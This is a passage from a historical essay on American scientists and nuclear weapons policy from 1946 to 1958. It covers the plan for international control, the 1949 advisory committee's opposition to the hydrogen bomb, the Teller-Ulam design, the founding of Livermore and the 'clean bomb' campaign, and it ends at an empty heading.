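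Civilian control also left open what work the civilians would do. The Act let the President order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and when the Commission took over in January 1947, its main business was making them. Oppenheimer, who chaired its General Advisory Committee, testified in 1954 that the committee had concluded without debate, and with some melancholy, that atomic weapons were the Commission's principal job. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, records that research director James Fisk warned the Commission in 1947 to support basic research only with great caution. The younger scientists had fought over who would run the laboratories rather than what the laboratories would do, partly because they hoped an international agreement would soon make bomb production unnecessary.

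### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed his Under Secretary, Dean Acheson, to head a committee on international control. The committee chose five consultants to draw up a plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency that Selznick wrote about. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. He began by teaching the others the physics and soon dominated the group.

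*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed to take the dangerous activities away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and run the plants that could yield bomb material, while nations and private firms would keep the safe activities, such as research with small quantities. Many earlier proposals would have let nations run such plants if they promised not to make bombs, leaving inspectors to judge what each country intended. Under the report's plan, any uranium mine or separation plant in national hands would itself be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also do its own research, to attract good scientists and to recognize new dangers early.

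The plan had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by adding contaminants that would spoil it for bombs, so that some reactors could safely remain under national control. Many scientists doubted this would work. A committee that Groves appointed, which included Oppenheimer, warned that denaturing might not delay a bomb by even a year if a country had secretly built plants to reverse the process.

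The order of the steps was a bigger problem. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial plants, and only then explosives. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let foreigners manage its uranium while the Americans still had a growing arsenal.

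The day before the consultants delivered their plan, Truman and Byrnes chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present it to the United Nations. "We're lost," Oppenheimer told William Higinbotham, the head of the Los Alamos association. Baruch insisted that violators be punished and that the permanent members of the Security Council lose the power to veto the punishment. He also wanted atomic bombs stockpiled at bases for use against aggressors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the bases were "all too obviously pointed at the U.S.S.R."

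Baruch presented his version on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that nations should first renounce atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. On July 1 the United States began testing bombs on a fleet of ships at Bikini, in the Pacific. In September a committee of scientists from all the delegations, including the Soviet one, agreed that they saw no technical barrier to control, but they expressly set aside the political questions. The negotiators never agreed on the veto, and in the spring of 1948 they declared a deadlock.

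Baruch made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but the consultants' version would probably have failed too. It would have required the Soviet Union, a closed country, to admit foreign managers, and Stalin was already building a bomb. Oppenheimer had more influence over this plan than any scientist had over the use of the bomb in 1945. He largely wrote it, and the government published it as a basis for discussion. But the President chose who would negotiate and on what terms. The scientists' associations held back from criticizing Baruch in public and left the lobbying to Oppenheimer.

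### Why the campaign faded

The scientists had assumed that people who knew the facts would demand international control. Einstein wrote in a January 1947 fundraising letter for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) that control could come only through "the aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world". Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from the summer of 1946 that had tested this hope. Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and most who offered a guess expected other countries to have it before long. But half said they were not worried about it at all, and those who knew of the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb. Many believed both that the secret would not last and that the country should keep it. Wider knowledge of the facts could not have resolved this inconsistency, because people already knew the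 most important one. Eberhart found that most of those who were not worried felt they could do nothing about the bomb, or left it to the government.

Money was also short. The Federation spent about $23,400 from January to August 1946 and was $10,000 in debt by September. Einstein's committee raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal, and in November it began a campaign for $1 million, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). But the committee was tax-exempt, so it could not pay for the Federation's lobbying. By 1948 its members disagreed over whether to advocate a world government, an alliance against totalitarian states, or patience with the United Nations. The committee stopped raising money that June. The Federation's membership reached nearly 2,500 the same year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*, but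 by then it had begun admitting scientists who had never worked on the bomb, so the figure is a poor measure of how many of the original campaigners were left.

Fear of being taken for Communists did further damage. In Congress in July 1946, Representative J. Parnell Thomas attacked the Oak Ridge scientists as subversives, partly because they wrote to people abroad. Drueding, following Wang's research in FBI files, reports that two Federation leaders, probably including Higinbotham, then told the Attorney General they feared a Communist takeover of their organization. Two days later the campaign's education committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and thirteen of its fourteen staff resigned. From 1947, scientists with left-wing connections also found it increasingly hard to get security clearances.

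In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (2023), John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, generously credits the regime the campaigners fostered with helping to make the attacks on Japan the only use of nuclear weapons in war. Civilian control may have helped, but the regime the scientists wanted most was never created, and they had expected war without it. The *Bulletin* outlasted the movement and is still published online. By 1949 many of its allies in the associations were declining to comment on science policy because it was "outside their field of competence", much as the Scientific Panel had said of politics in June 1945.

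## Advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped to build it, 1949 to 1952

In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, which showed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for an effort on the hydrogen bomb as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. Teller and Lawrence lobbied for this too. The AEC asked Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee (GAC) for advice on the proposal.

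The scientists on the committee had changed their minds about this weapon before, as *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts. In June 1945 the Scientific Panel recommended research on a hydrogen bomb. That September, after Hiroshima, it opposed the idea, and Arthur Compton wrote that its members would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with such a weapon. Early in 1947, when the talks on international control had stalled, Fermi urged the AEC to resume the work, and the GAC supported a small programme. In October 1949 the committee therefore had to decide whether to turn slow research into a crash programme.

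### The report of October 30, 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make that effort.

Oppenheimer arrived undecided. He had written to Conant on October 21 that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", though he saw dangers in relying on it to save the country. Conant had told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body". On Saturday, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, Conant opposed the bomb on moral grounds. Fermi thought scientists had to explore it, and Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway. By Sunday all eight men opposed a crash programme.

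The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the AEC to study how to produce more bomb material, put more effort into atomic bombs for battlefield use, and develop "boosters", atomic bombs made more powerful by a little fusion fuel. But no member would endorse high-priority work on the hydrogen bomb. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Once it worked, designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen. Such a bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. All eight agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort, and they asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

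The advisers disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the bomb unconditionally. Oppenheimer and Conant thought it should, as did Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology; Cyril Smith, a metallurgist; and two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. In an annex, these six wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because a weapon with no limit to its power might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They hoped the United States could set an example by holding back and put some limit on war.

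Fermi and Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly in their own annex, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the weapon would have to test it, and existing instruments would probably detect the explosion. According to Lamperti, Rabi later said that he and Fermi had wanted a world conference to stop the research.

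The majority's plan depended on the Soviet government following a good example. Dean Acheson, then Secretary of State, asked after talking to Oppenheimer how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm that way. Fermi and Rabi's offer was more practical because it gave Stalin a reason to agree. Galison and Bernstein object that if atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, it is unclear why a Soviet hydrogen bomb would make an American one necessary. One answer is that a government that has already promised not to build the weapon has nothing left to bargain with. Fermi and Rabi did not address the harder question of what the United States should do if Stalin refused, and his refusal would not have made the weapon any less evil.

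### Which objections a better design could answer

In 1949 the committee had technical, strategic and moral objections to building the hydrogen bomb. A much better design in 1951 resolved only some of them.

| Objection in 1949 | Did the better design answer it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew how to make the bomb work | Yes |
| It would use up reactor capacity that could make material for atomic bombs | Largely, because the new design was comparatively cheap |
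| Atomic bombs were enough for retaliation | No |
| Restraint or a pledge might prevent a race | No, but waiting became riskier, because Soviet scientists might find the design too |
| Using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale | No, and the danger became more real |

That December, DuBridge put numbers on the strategic objections. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area, and he thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. Making one hydrogen bomb would take material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the hydrogen bomb would be two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. A better design would increase that saving, but there would still be no military targets large enough to need such a bomb.

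Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the Atomic Energy Act and now wanted the hydrogen bomb, challenged the moral objection by asking how burning 1,000 square miles with one hydrogen bomb differed from destroying the same area with 143 atomic bombs. The question was awkward for a committee that had just recommended improving the atomic arsenal. Its members gave two answers, both of which hold however the bomb works. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should try to make it better rather than worse. Fermi and Rabi had already argued in their annex that the hydrogen bomb had an advantage over atomic bombs only at sizes that went far beyond any military objective, whereas a commander could use a small atomic bomb against an airfield or a fleet.

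### Truman's decision and the order to keep silent

On November 9 the AEC's commissioners divided three to two against the bomb. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed it; Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the United States could do without the weapon if the Soviet Union was able to build it and might try. Smyth wrote back, "I don't know." The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. By late January Smyth and Pike were wavering.

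The public had heard almost nothing of this until a senator accidentally mentioned the bomb on television. The *Washington Post* took up the story on November 18, and Truman then forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it publicly. He appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. On January 31, 1950, they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal was reluctant, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He separately ordered Lilienthal to get his approval before releasing any more official information.

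Lilienthal took the news to the GAC that afternoon and wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party", especially when he told the members they were all gagged. Some asked whether they should resign. He urged them not to, and Oppenheimer needed special encouragement to stay.

The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union. On March 10 he secretly ordered preparations to produce hydrogen bombs, although nobody yet knew how to build one. Bethe testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that the AEC had had "no clear technical program" to follow when Truman made his January decision (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

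### Bethe and Fermi return to the work

Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949, Teller asked him to come back and work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe considered it, but then had a long talk with Victor Weisskopf, who had attended Wilson's meeting in 1945. They agreed that even if the United States won a war fought with such bombs, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe turned Teller down.

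At a meeting of the American Physical Society in early February 1950, Bethe, Weisskopf and ten other physicists issued a public appeal. They called the hydrogen bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first. They did not ask physicists to refuse to build it. Bethe went further in a letter of February 14, quoted by Wellerstein (2012) in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*. He wrote that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise" and that he could not work on it in good conscience. According to Galison and Bernstein, he added that he might change his mind if war broke out.

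War broke out in Korea that June, and Bethe joined the work during the summer. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982, he explains that he was "hoping to prove that thermonuclear weapons could not be made", which would have made both countries safer. The hope was reasonable, because the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had just found that Teller's design needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen made in reactors, than anyone had assumed. But Bethe could only show that existing designs would fail, and once he and his colleagues understood why, they would also know what problems a better design had to solve.

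Fermi went to Los Alamos the same summer and worked with Ulam. They calculated that fusion would die out in the deuterium. When Teller argued that autumn that better data might improve the prospects, Fermi answered that the data would probably confirm the bad news. His work did more to discredit the existing design than to advance it. His choice to work on the bomb is consistent with his view on the Saturday of the GAC meeting that scientists could explore it and leave open whether anyone should use it, but it conflicts with the annex he signed a day later, in which he and Rabi called even "the knowledge of its construction" a danger to humanity. Rabi consulted for a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton.

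### The Teller-Ulam design

In Teller's original design, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium until it began to fuse. The deuterium lost heat too quickly for the reaction to keep going, and the tritium that might have helped was extremely expensive. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

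Ulam and Teller solved the problem in early 1951. In a report dated March 9, they proposed using the atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density instead of just heating it. Nuclei packed closely together collide more often, so the fuel can burn before it cools or flies apart. Teller saw that X-rays from the atomic bomb could compress the fuel, a process called radiation implosion. By April he had designed a new type of bomb on paper.

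Oppenheimer held a meeting on the design at Princeton in June 1951. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe recalls that he presented the design because Teller expected Oppenheimer and Rabi to take it better from Bethe. Bethe had given up hope of proving the weapon impossible. He thought the idea was almost sure to work, so the Russians could presumably do it too. He spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos, where the theorists had to overcome major difficulties before the first test.

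Bethe never said that his moral objection had been mistaken. In the 1954 essay he still called the hydrogen bomb "a calamity" and thought the government should have explored an agreement first. He explained that a country already in a race must try to win, though it can also try to prevent the race from starting. But he also argued that the United States would "still be in quite a good position" if the Soviet Union alone had hydrogen bombs, because the largest American atomic bombs were reportedly half as powerful as the Soviet weapon. This weakens his reason for joining, because if the country could lose the race and still be in a good position, he did not have to help win it. Being ahead may still have been safer, but that is a modest benefit to set against work he had called morally wrong.

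Bethe was also unsure whether the Soviet Union had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. An editor's note to a later edition of his essay confirms that Soviet scientists had begun by 1949, if not earlier. American restraint could not have prevented that work from starting, though an agreement might have kept the Soviets from testing a bomb.

### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer neither resigned nor encouraged others to join. When Los Alamos was struggling to recruit theorists in 1950, its director, Norris Bradbury, complained that Oppenheimer was "neutral". A panel that Oppenheimer chaired that winter advised the laboratory to concentrate on atomic bombs, because a hydrogen bomb was at best a distant prospect. The advice was sound on the evidence then available, though Strauss thought Oppenheimer was sabotaging the programme. Oppenheimer revised it when the evidence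 changed. Bethe recalls that at Princeton Oppenheimer warmly supported the new design, and that the GAC then allocated more money than Los Alamos had requested.

At his 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He also testified that the GAC would never have opposed the bomb in 1949 if the new design had been proposed then. If so, the technical objections had decided the matter, because the new design did not answer the moral ones. That is very hard to reconcile with the annex to the GAC's 1949 report, which said that nobody should ever produce the bomb.

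Oppenheimer had a motive to play down his moral objections in 1954, when the government was using his opposition to the bomb against him. But that opposition was probably never as firm as the annex made it sound. Nine days before he signed the annex, he had called exploring the weapon unavoidable, and in 1957 he suggested to an interviewer that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He could not speak for the rest of the committee, however. When Conant left the GAC in June 1952, he wrote in his diary that he was through with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

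### The proposal to postpone the first test

Oppenheimer tried once more to stop the hydrogen bomb after he had accepted that it would work. In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel on arms control, whose members included Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. Los Alamos had scheduled the first full test, code-named Mike, for the autumn. The panel urged the government to postpone it and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test hydrogen bombs. Its members argued that neither country could develop one without tests.

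This was close to Fermi and Rabi's plan of 1949, and it too needed no inspectors. Its weakness was that a hydrogen bomb was hard to define. The United States had already ignited a small amount of fusion fuel in a test in May 1951. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but Bethe, who led the American analysis, did not consider it a true hydrogen bomb. Negotiators would probably have had to limit the size of explosions instead. Stalin might have refused that too, but asking him would have done little harm. The Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, so the United States would have kept its lead despite a delay of some months. But officials in 1952 could not know this, and the panel found no support in Washington.

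Bethe also asked for a postponement, but for a different reason. In a letter to Dean that September, which Wellerstein published, he worried that a test on November 1, three days before the presidential election, might become a campaign issue and lead Americans to think they could risk a major war. He wanted to wait about two weeks, and wrote that a delay of up to a month would be "almost unnoticeable". Truman also hoped to hold the test after the election, but the AEC's advisers told him that even a short delay would be too wasteful.

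Mike exploded on schedule at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific, with a force of about 10.4 million tons of TNT, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was the size of a house, and no aircraft could have carried it. Two weeks later the United States tested an atomic bomb without fusion fuel that was forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That test supported the GAC's argument that the country could retaliate adequately without hydrogen bombs, but by then the country had both kinds of bomb.

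### What resignation might have achieved

No member of the GAC resigned over Truman's decision. Fermi and Rowe left in 1950 when their terms ended. Five of the eight who had opposed the bomb were still on the committee when *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) described its work to other physicists. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left in the summer of 1952, after supporters of the hydrogen bomb had campaigned against Oppenheimer's reappointment.

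A joint resignation in February 1950 would have revealed to Americans that every adviser at the October meeting had opposed a crash programme. The government did not declassify the committee's report until 1974. Public opinion was also less settled than the cheers in Congress suggested. A poll around the time of the announcement found 73 percent in favour of building the bomb and 18 percent against, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March that share had risen to 68 percent, though most people expected the attempt to fail. Eight prominent resignations might have forced a public debate on Fermi and Rabi's proposal.

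If the members had resigned, they would probably not have stopped the work. Truman had the support of Acheson, the Joint Chiefs and much of Congress, and the Korean War began less than five months after his decision. An aide to McMahon already wanted the AEC to fill its vacancies with people who favoured the bomb. The members would also have given up their access to officials, which Oppenheimer used to put forward the 1952 proposal. But even with that access they did not persuade Truman to reconsider, so they would have lost less by resigning than Lilienthal feared.

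Some physicists also protested by refusing to work on the bomb. Richard Feynman turned down both Los Alamos and Princeton, and Bradbury blamed his recruiting troubles partly on the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf. Even so, the theoretical division at Los Alamos grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, denied that the work had gone more slowly than was technically feasible, which would mean that the refusals of 1950, including his own, had not delayed it. He was defending the laboratory against Teller's complaints, but he had a good case, because the programme lacked a workable idea until 1951.

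Refusing to work on the bomb would have mattered more after March 1951, when Los Alamos had a design and needed skilled theorists to turn it into a device within eighteen months. Any delay would have given Oppenheimer's panel more time to argue for a test ban. But in the spring of 1952, as the panel began its work, Bethe was at Los Alamos helping to prepare Mike for its November test.

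## Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the Livermore laboratory: scientists who became weapons advocates

While Bethe was helping to prepare the Mike test, Edward Teller was campaigning for a second weapons laboratory. He had left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951, after its director, Norris Bradbury, put someone else in charge of building the hydrogen bomb. Unlike Bethe and Oppenheimer, who at first opposed the bomb and later accepted it, Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez had pressed for it since the Soviet test of 1949. Teller argued for new weapons for the rest of his life.

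### Teller before Livermore

Teller was interested in fusion before Los Alamos existed. Fermi suggested to him in 1941 that an atomic bomb might ignite heavy hydrogen, and in the summer of 1942 Teller took the idea to Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley. At Los Alamos he resented Oppenheimer's choice of Bethe to lead the theoretical division, and he neglected calculations for the plutonium bomb to work on the hydrogen bomb. The historian Gregg Herken reports in *Notes for Chapter Eight* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* that in late 1944 or early 1945 Teller asked George Kistiakowsky, the head of the explosives division, to assign some of his staff to the hydrogen bomb. Kistiakowsky refused, and later recalled that he "was only interested in ending the war quickest".

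After Japan surrendered, Teller urged Bethe to seek the directorship of Los Alamos, arguing, as Bethe remembered it, "that we have a new enemy". Teller offered to stay if the laboratory would either work intensively on the hydrogen bomb or test a dozen atomic bombs a year. Bradbury could promise neither, and Teller left for Chicago early in 1946. He blamed a lack of will for the slow progress that followed, but *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter from a history of the programme, describes shortages of computing power and tritium as obvious technical obstacles that Teller himself recognized.

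Teller had personal reasons to fear the Soviet Union. He grew up in a Jewish family in Budapest and was eleven when Communists seized power in 1919 and ruled for four months. An antisemitic regime followed, and he later left Germany because of Hitler. In 1938 Stalin's police arrested his friend Lev Landau, a leading Soviet physicist. Hungary's postwar Communist government deported his mother and sister from Budapest in 1951 and did not let them emigrate until 1959.

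This kind of experience cannot fully explain Teller's views. Leo Szilard also came from a Jewish family in Budapest and lived through the same events in 1919, but he spent the Cold War campaigning for arms control. Teller came to oppose arms control agreements, but in 1946 he publicly welcomed the plan for international ownership of atomic energy that Oppenheimer had largely written. His politics changed a good deal between 1942 and 1949, but his interest in the hydrogen bomb hardly did.

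### Lawrence and Alvarez take up the hydrogen bomb

Lawrence's support for a large arsenal also dated from 1945. That August, Oppenheimer drafted the Scientific Panel's letter to Stimson about future research, in which he doubted that better atomic weapons could do much to end war. Lawrence proposed saying instead that the country "must stockpile and continue intensive development of atomic weapons", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb, but the final letter left this out. On August 16, Lawrence wrote to a former teacher that the world would surely realize war was no longer possible. Alvarez had watched the attack on Hiroshima from an accompanying aircraft, and on the flight back he wrote to his young son that such a destructive force "may realize Nobel's dreams" of ending war. Both men were describing deterrence, and neither thought it required the United States to stop making more or better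 bombs.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Lawrence and his allies went to see Teller at Los Alamos and then lobbied in Washington. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that they were "drooling at the prospect" of a hydrogen bomb. Lawrence also had a professional interest. Hacker (1993) explains in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* that Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley had largely dropped out of military research after the war because the armed forces had no use for its speciality, particle accelerators. The hydrogen bomb seemed to need large amounts of tritium, and Lawrence proposed making it with a giant accelerator.

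The AEC approved a prototype accelerator little more than a week after Truman's announcement of January 1950. It was sixty feet long and sixty feet across, too big for Berkeley, so Lawrence's team put it on a disused naval air station at Livermore, forty miles away. The local paper's headline was "$7,000,000 Atomic Research Project Coming Here." The machine never ran smoothly, and the AEC cancelled the project in August 1952, after prospectors had found plenty of uranium in Colorado and new reactors were expected to produce cheaper material. Lawrence's conviction and his laboratory's interest both gave him reason to lobby in 1950, so we can't tell from his lobbying that year which motivated him. But his draft of August 1945 shows that he held the conviction before the accelerator project began.

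### How the second laboratory came about

Teller wanted a laboratory that would compete with Los Alamos, but the AEC, its chairman Gordon Dean, and Oppenheimer all opposed the idea. Teller took his case to the Defense Department and to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. David Griggs, the chief scientist of the Air Force, was a valuable ally. He had worked on radar with Alvarez during the war and met Lawrence then, a connection that historians have overlooked, according to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020). By late 1951 the Air Force supported a second laboratory.

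Lawrence made the idea of a second weapons laboratory easy to accept. In December 1951 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, asked him about putting one near Berkeley. Lawrence gave the planning to Herbert York, a thirty-year-old former student. York had helped lead a Berkeley team that measured the temperature of burning fusion fuel in a May 1951 test, and he proposed to begin with more work of that kind, in support of Los Alamos. Hacker reports that Dean and Oppenheimer both later testified that they had changed their minds. The proposal now had a site, a famous patron and what Dean called "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows". Livermore opened on September 2, 1952, with 123 staff and a planned budget of $600,000.

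Teller had put pressure on the AEC, and Lawrence had offered it an easy way to relieve that pressure. In Selznick's terms this was closer to informal than to formal co-optation, because the AEC made a real concession. Teller's allies were still not satisfied. The day after Eisenhower's inauguration in January 1953, the acting chairman of the Joint Committee told him that its staff had compiled a massive chronology to show the AEC's half-heartedness about the hydrogen bomb, according to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission 1952-1960*.

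The new laboratory's first tests failed. In Nevada in 1953, one device released so little energy that it left its steel tower bent but standing. Scientists at Los Alamos resented Livermore because journalists had credited it with Mike, and Los Alamos National Laboratory admits that they were gleeful at the failure. A Livermore hydrogen bomb design failed at Bikini in 1954. Livermore's growth hardly slowed, and before its first success it had more than a thousand staff and an annual budget of $14 million.

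Livermore first tested successful hydrogen bomb designs in the Pacific in 1956. By then Los Alamos had tested Mike and a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the Soviet Union had tested a true hydrogen bomb. The advocates had called for a second laboratory because they feared losing the race for the hydrogen bomb, but the laboratory played almost no part in the outcome.

### Were the advocates right about the Soviet Union?

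Teller and Lawrence were right that Soviet scientists were working on the hydrogen bomb. Igor Tamm's group of physicists in Moscow began calculations in June 1948, and that autumn one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, proposed the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The calculations and Sakharov's proposal both came about a year before the General Advisory Committee advised against a crash programme. Sakharov, who later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter Stalin, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leadership would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

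The timing gives less support to Teller's fear that the Soviets might already be ahead. The Soviets did not discover radiation implosion, which made Mike work, until the spring of 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam. Their programme is a good argument that the United States would eventually have needed some answer to a hydrogen bomb. But it is a weaker argument for refusing to explore a test ban in 1952, when the Americans had the lead, and it does not show that the country needed two laboratories.

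### What competition changed

In her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis traces the behaviour of Los Alamos and Livermore to military demand, support in Congress for competition, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the second laboratory. Livermore could not win orders by making what Los Alamos already made, so its designers had a reason to promise bolder weapons. At a naval conference in 1956, Teller declared that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine's missile, which meant making it less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. The promise was less risky than his audience supposed, because York had told the AEC a few days earlier that the laboratory was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb.

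In June 1957 the Navy gave Livermore the job of designing the warhead for its new Polaris missile, and the first submarine to carry the missile went on patrol in November 1960. Polaris is the strongest example in the advocates' favor, because missiles on submarines make deterrence safer and Livermore's designers helped to provide them sooner. An enemy cannot easily find a submarine at sea, so a country with missiles there can wait out a false alarm instead of having to fire before it loses its weapons.

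Competition also gave the armed services more say over what the laboratories made, because they could take their orders to either one. In January 1958 Bradbury complained to the AEC that during the war the military "would not have dreamed" of telling Los Alamos what size or shape of bomb it wanted. His laboratory now received such instructions, and he feared it would become "a factory for making atomic bombs". Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* prints the letter, in which he compares the yearly improvements to a car maker's new fenders. The scientists who had campaigned for civilian control in 1946 had not foreseen civilian laboratories competing for military orders.

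The careers of Livermore's designers depended on testing, since only a test could show whether a new design worked. But the laboratory itself could survive without tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing from late 1958 until September 1961, and in those years Livermore added a thousand employees and its budget rose from $55 million to $78 million, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (*Science & Technology Review*, 1998). Its staff turned to computer models, a nuclear engine for unmanned aircraft, and plans to dig canals with nuclear explosions. Anyone at Livermore who opposed a test ban in 1957 to save the laboratory was mistaken about the danger, though nobody could have known that yet.

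### The "clean bomb"

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and public pressure for a test ban grew. Most fallout comes from fission, and many hydrogen bombs got much of their energy from a uranium casing that split when neutrons from the fusion fuel struck it. Designers could reduce the fallout by replacing the uranium with a material that would not split, but this made the bomb much less powerful for its weight.

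On June 24, 1957, Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, brought Teller, Lawrence and their Livermore colleague Mark Mills to see Eisenhower. They told him they could develop clean weapons with more tests. Teller and Lawrence then told reporters about bombs that were 96 percent "pure". Two days later Eisenhower predicted that within a few years there would be "an absolutely clean bomb" that would harm no innocent bystanders.

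A five-megaton bomb that is 96 percent pure still gets four percent of its energy from fission. That is equal to 200,000 tons of TNT, about thirteen times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, all of which came from fission. The neutrons from fusion would also make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. York had written to the AEC in October 1956 about clean bombs, calculating that they would weigh three to five times as much as standard ones, too much for the missiles the country was planning. Bradbury had warned that making bombs cleaner meant giving up explosive power. Brotherhood of the Bomb finds that Strauss ignored this. The small bomb that York had described to the AEC before the naval conference used enriched uranium in its second stage, which produced far more fallout. Livermore won the Polaris contract in the same month that its founders were promoting clean weapons at the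 White House.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called it "a stupid thing to discuss clean atomic weapons", according to notes of a White House *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957). He was too dismissive, because a bomb with less fallout would spare many people downwind, some of them in neutral countries. But Americans were most likely to benefit if Soviet bombs were cleaner, and Eisenhower seems to have seen this. At the end of the meeting he suggested sharing the technology with "the other fellow". Outside his office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would not be a good idea. There was a sound reason for secrecy, since sharing would have revealed how to make an efficient fusion weapon. Still, the request suggests that protecting bystanders mattered less to Teller than keeping the lead.

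The meeting impressed Eisenhower but did not settle his policy. On August 21 he offered to suspend testing for up to two years as part of a disarmament agreement, subject to conditions (Eisenhower, 1957, *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*). Teller kept up the campaign in *Life* magazine and in a book, and became director of Livermore in April 1958. That July, in a message printed by the State Department (1958), he and Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, proposed "a limited test moratorium" to meet public concern about fallout. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reacted coolly. By then Eisenhower was moving towards a complete halt, which began that autumn.

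Lawrence had begun to disagree with Teller about a test ban. He had come to think that visits between American and Soviet scientists might achieve more than inspections, and in the summer of 1958 he went to Geneva to discuss with Soviet experts how to detect secret tests. Bethe, who had expected him to resist a ban, said that "Lawrence surprised us". Lawrence fell ill during the talks and died in August.

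### Teller against the test ban

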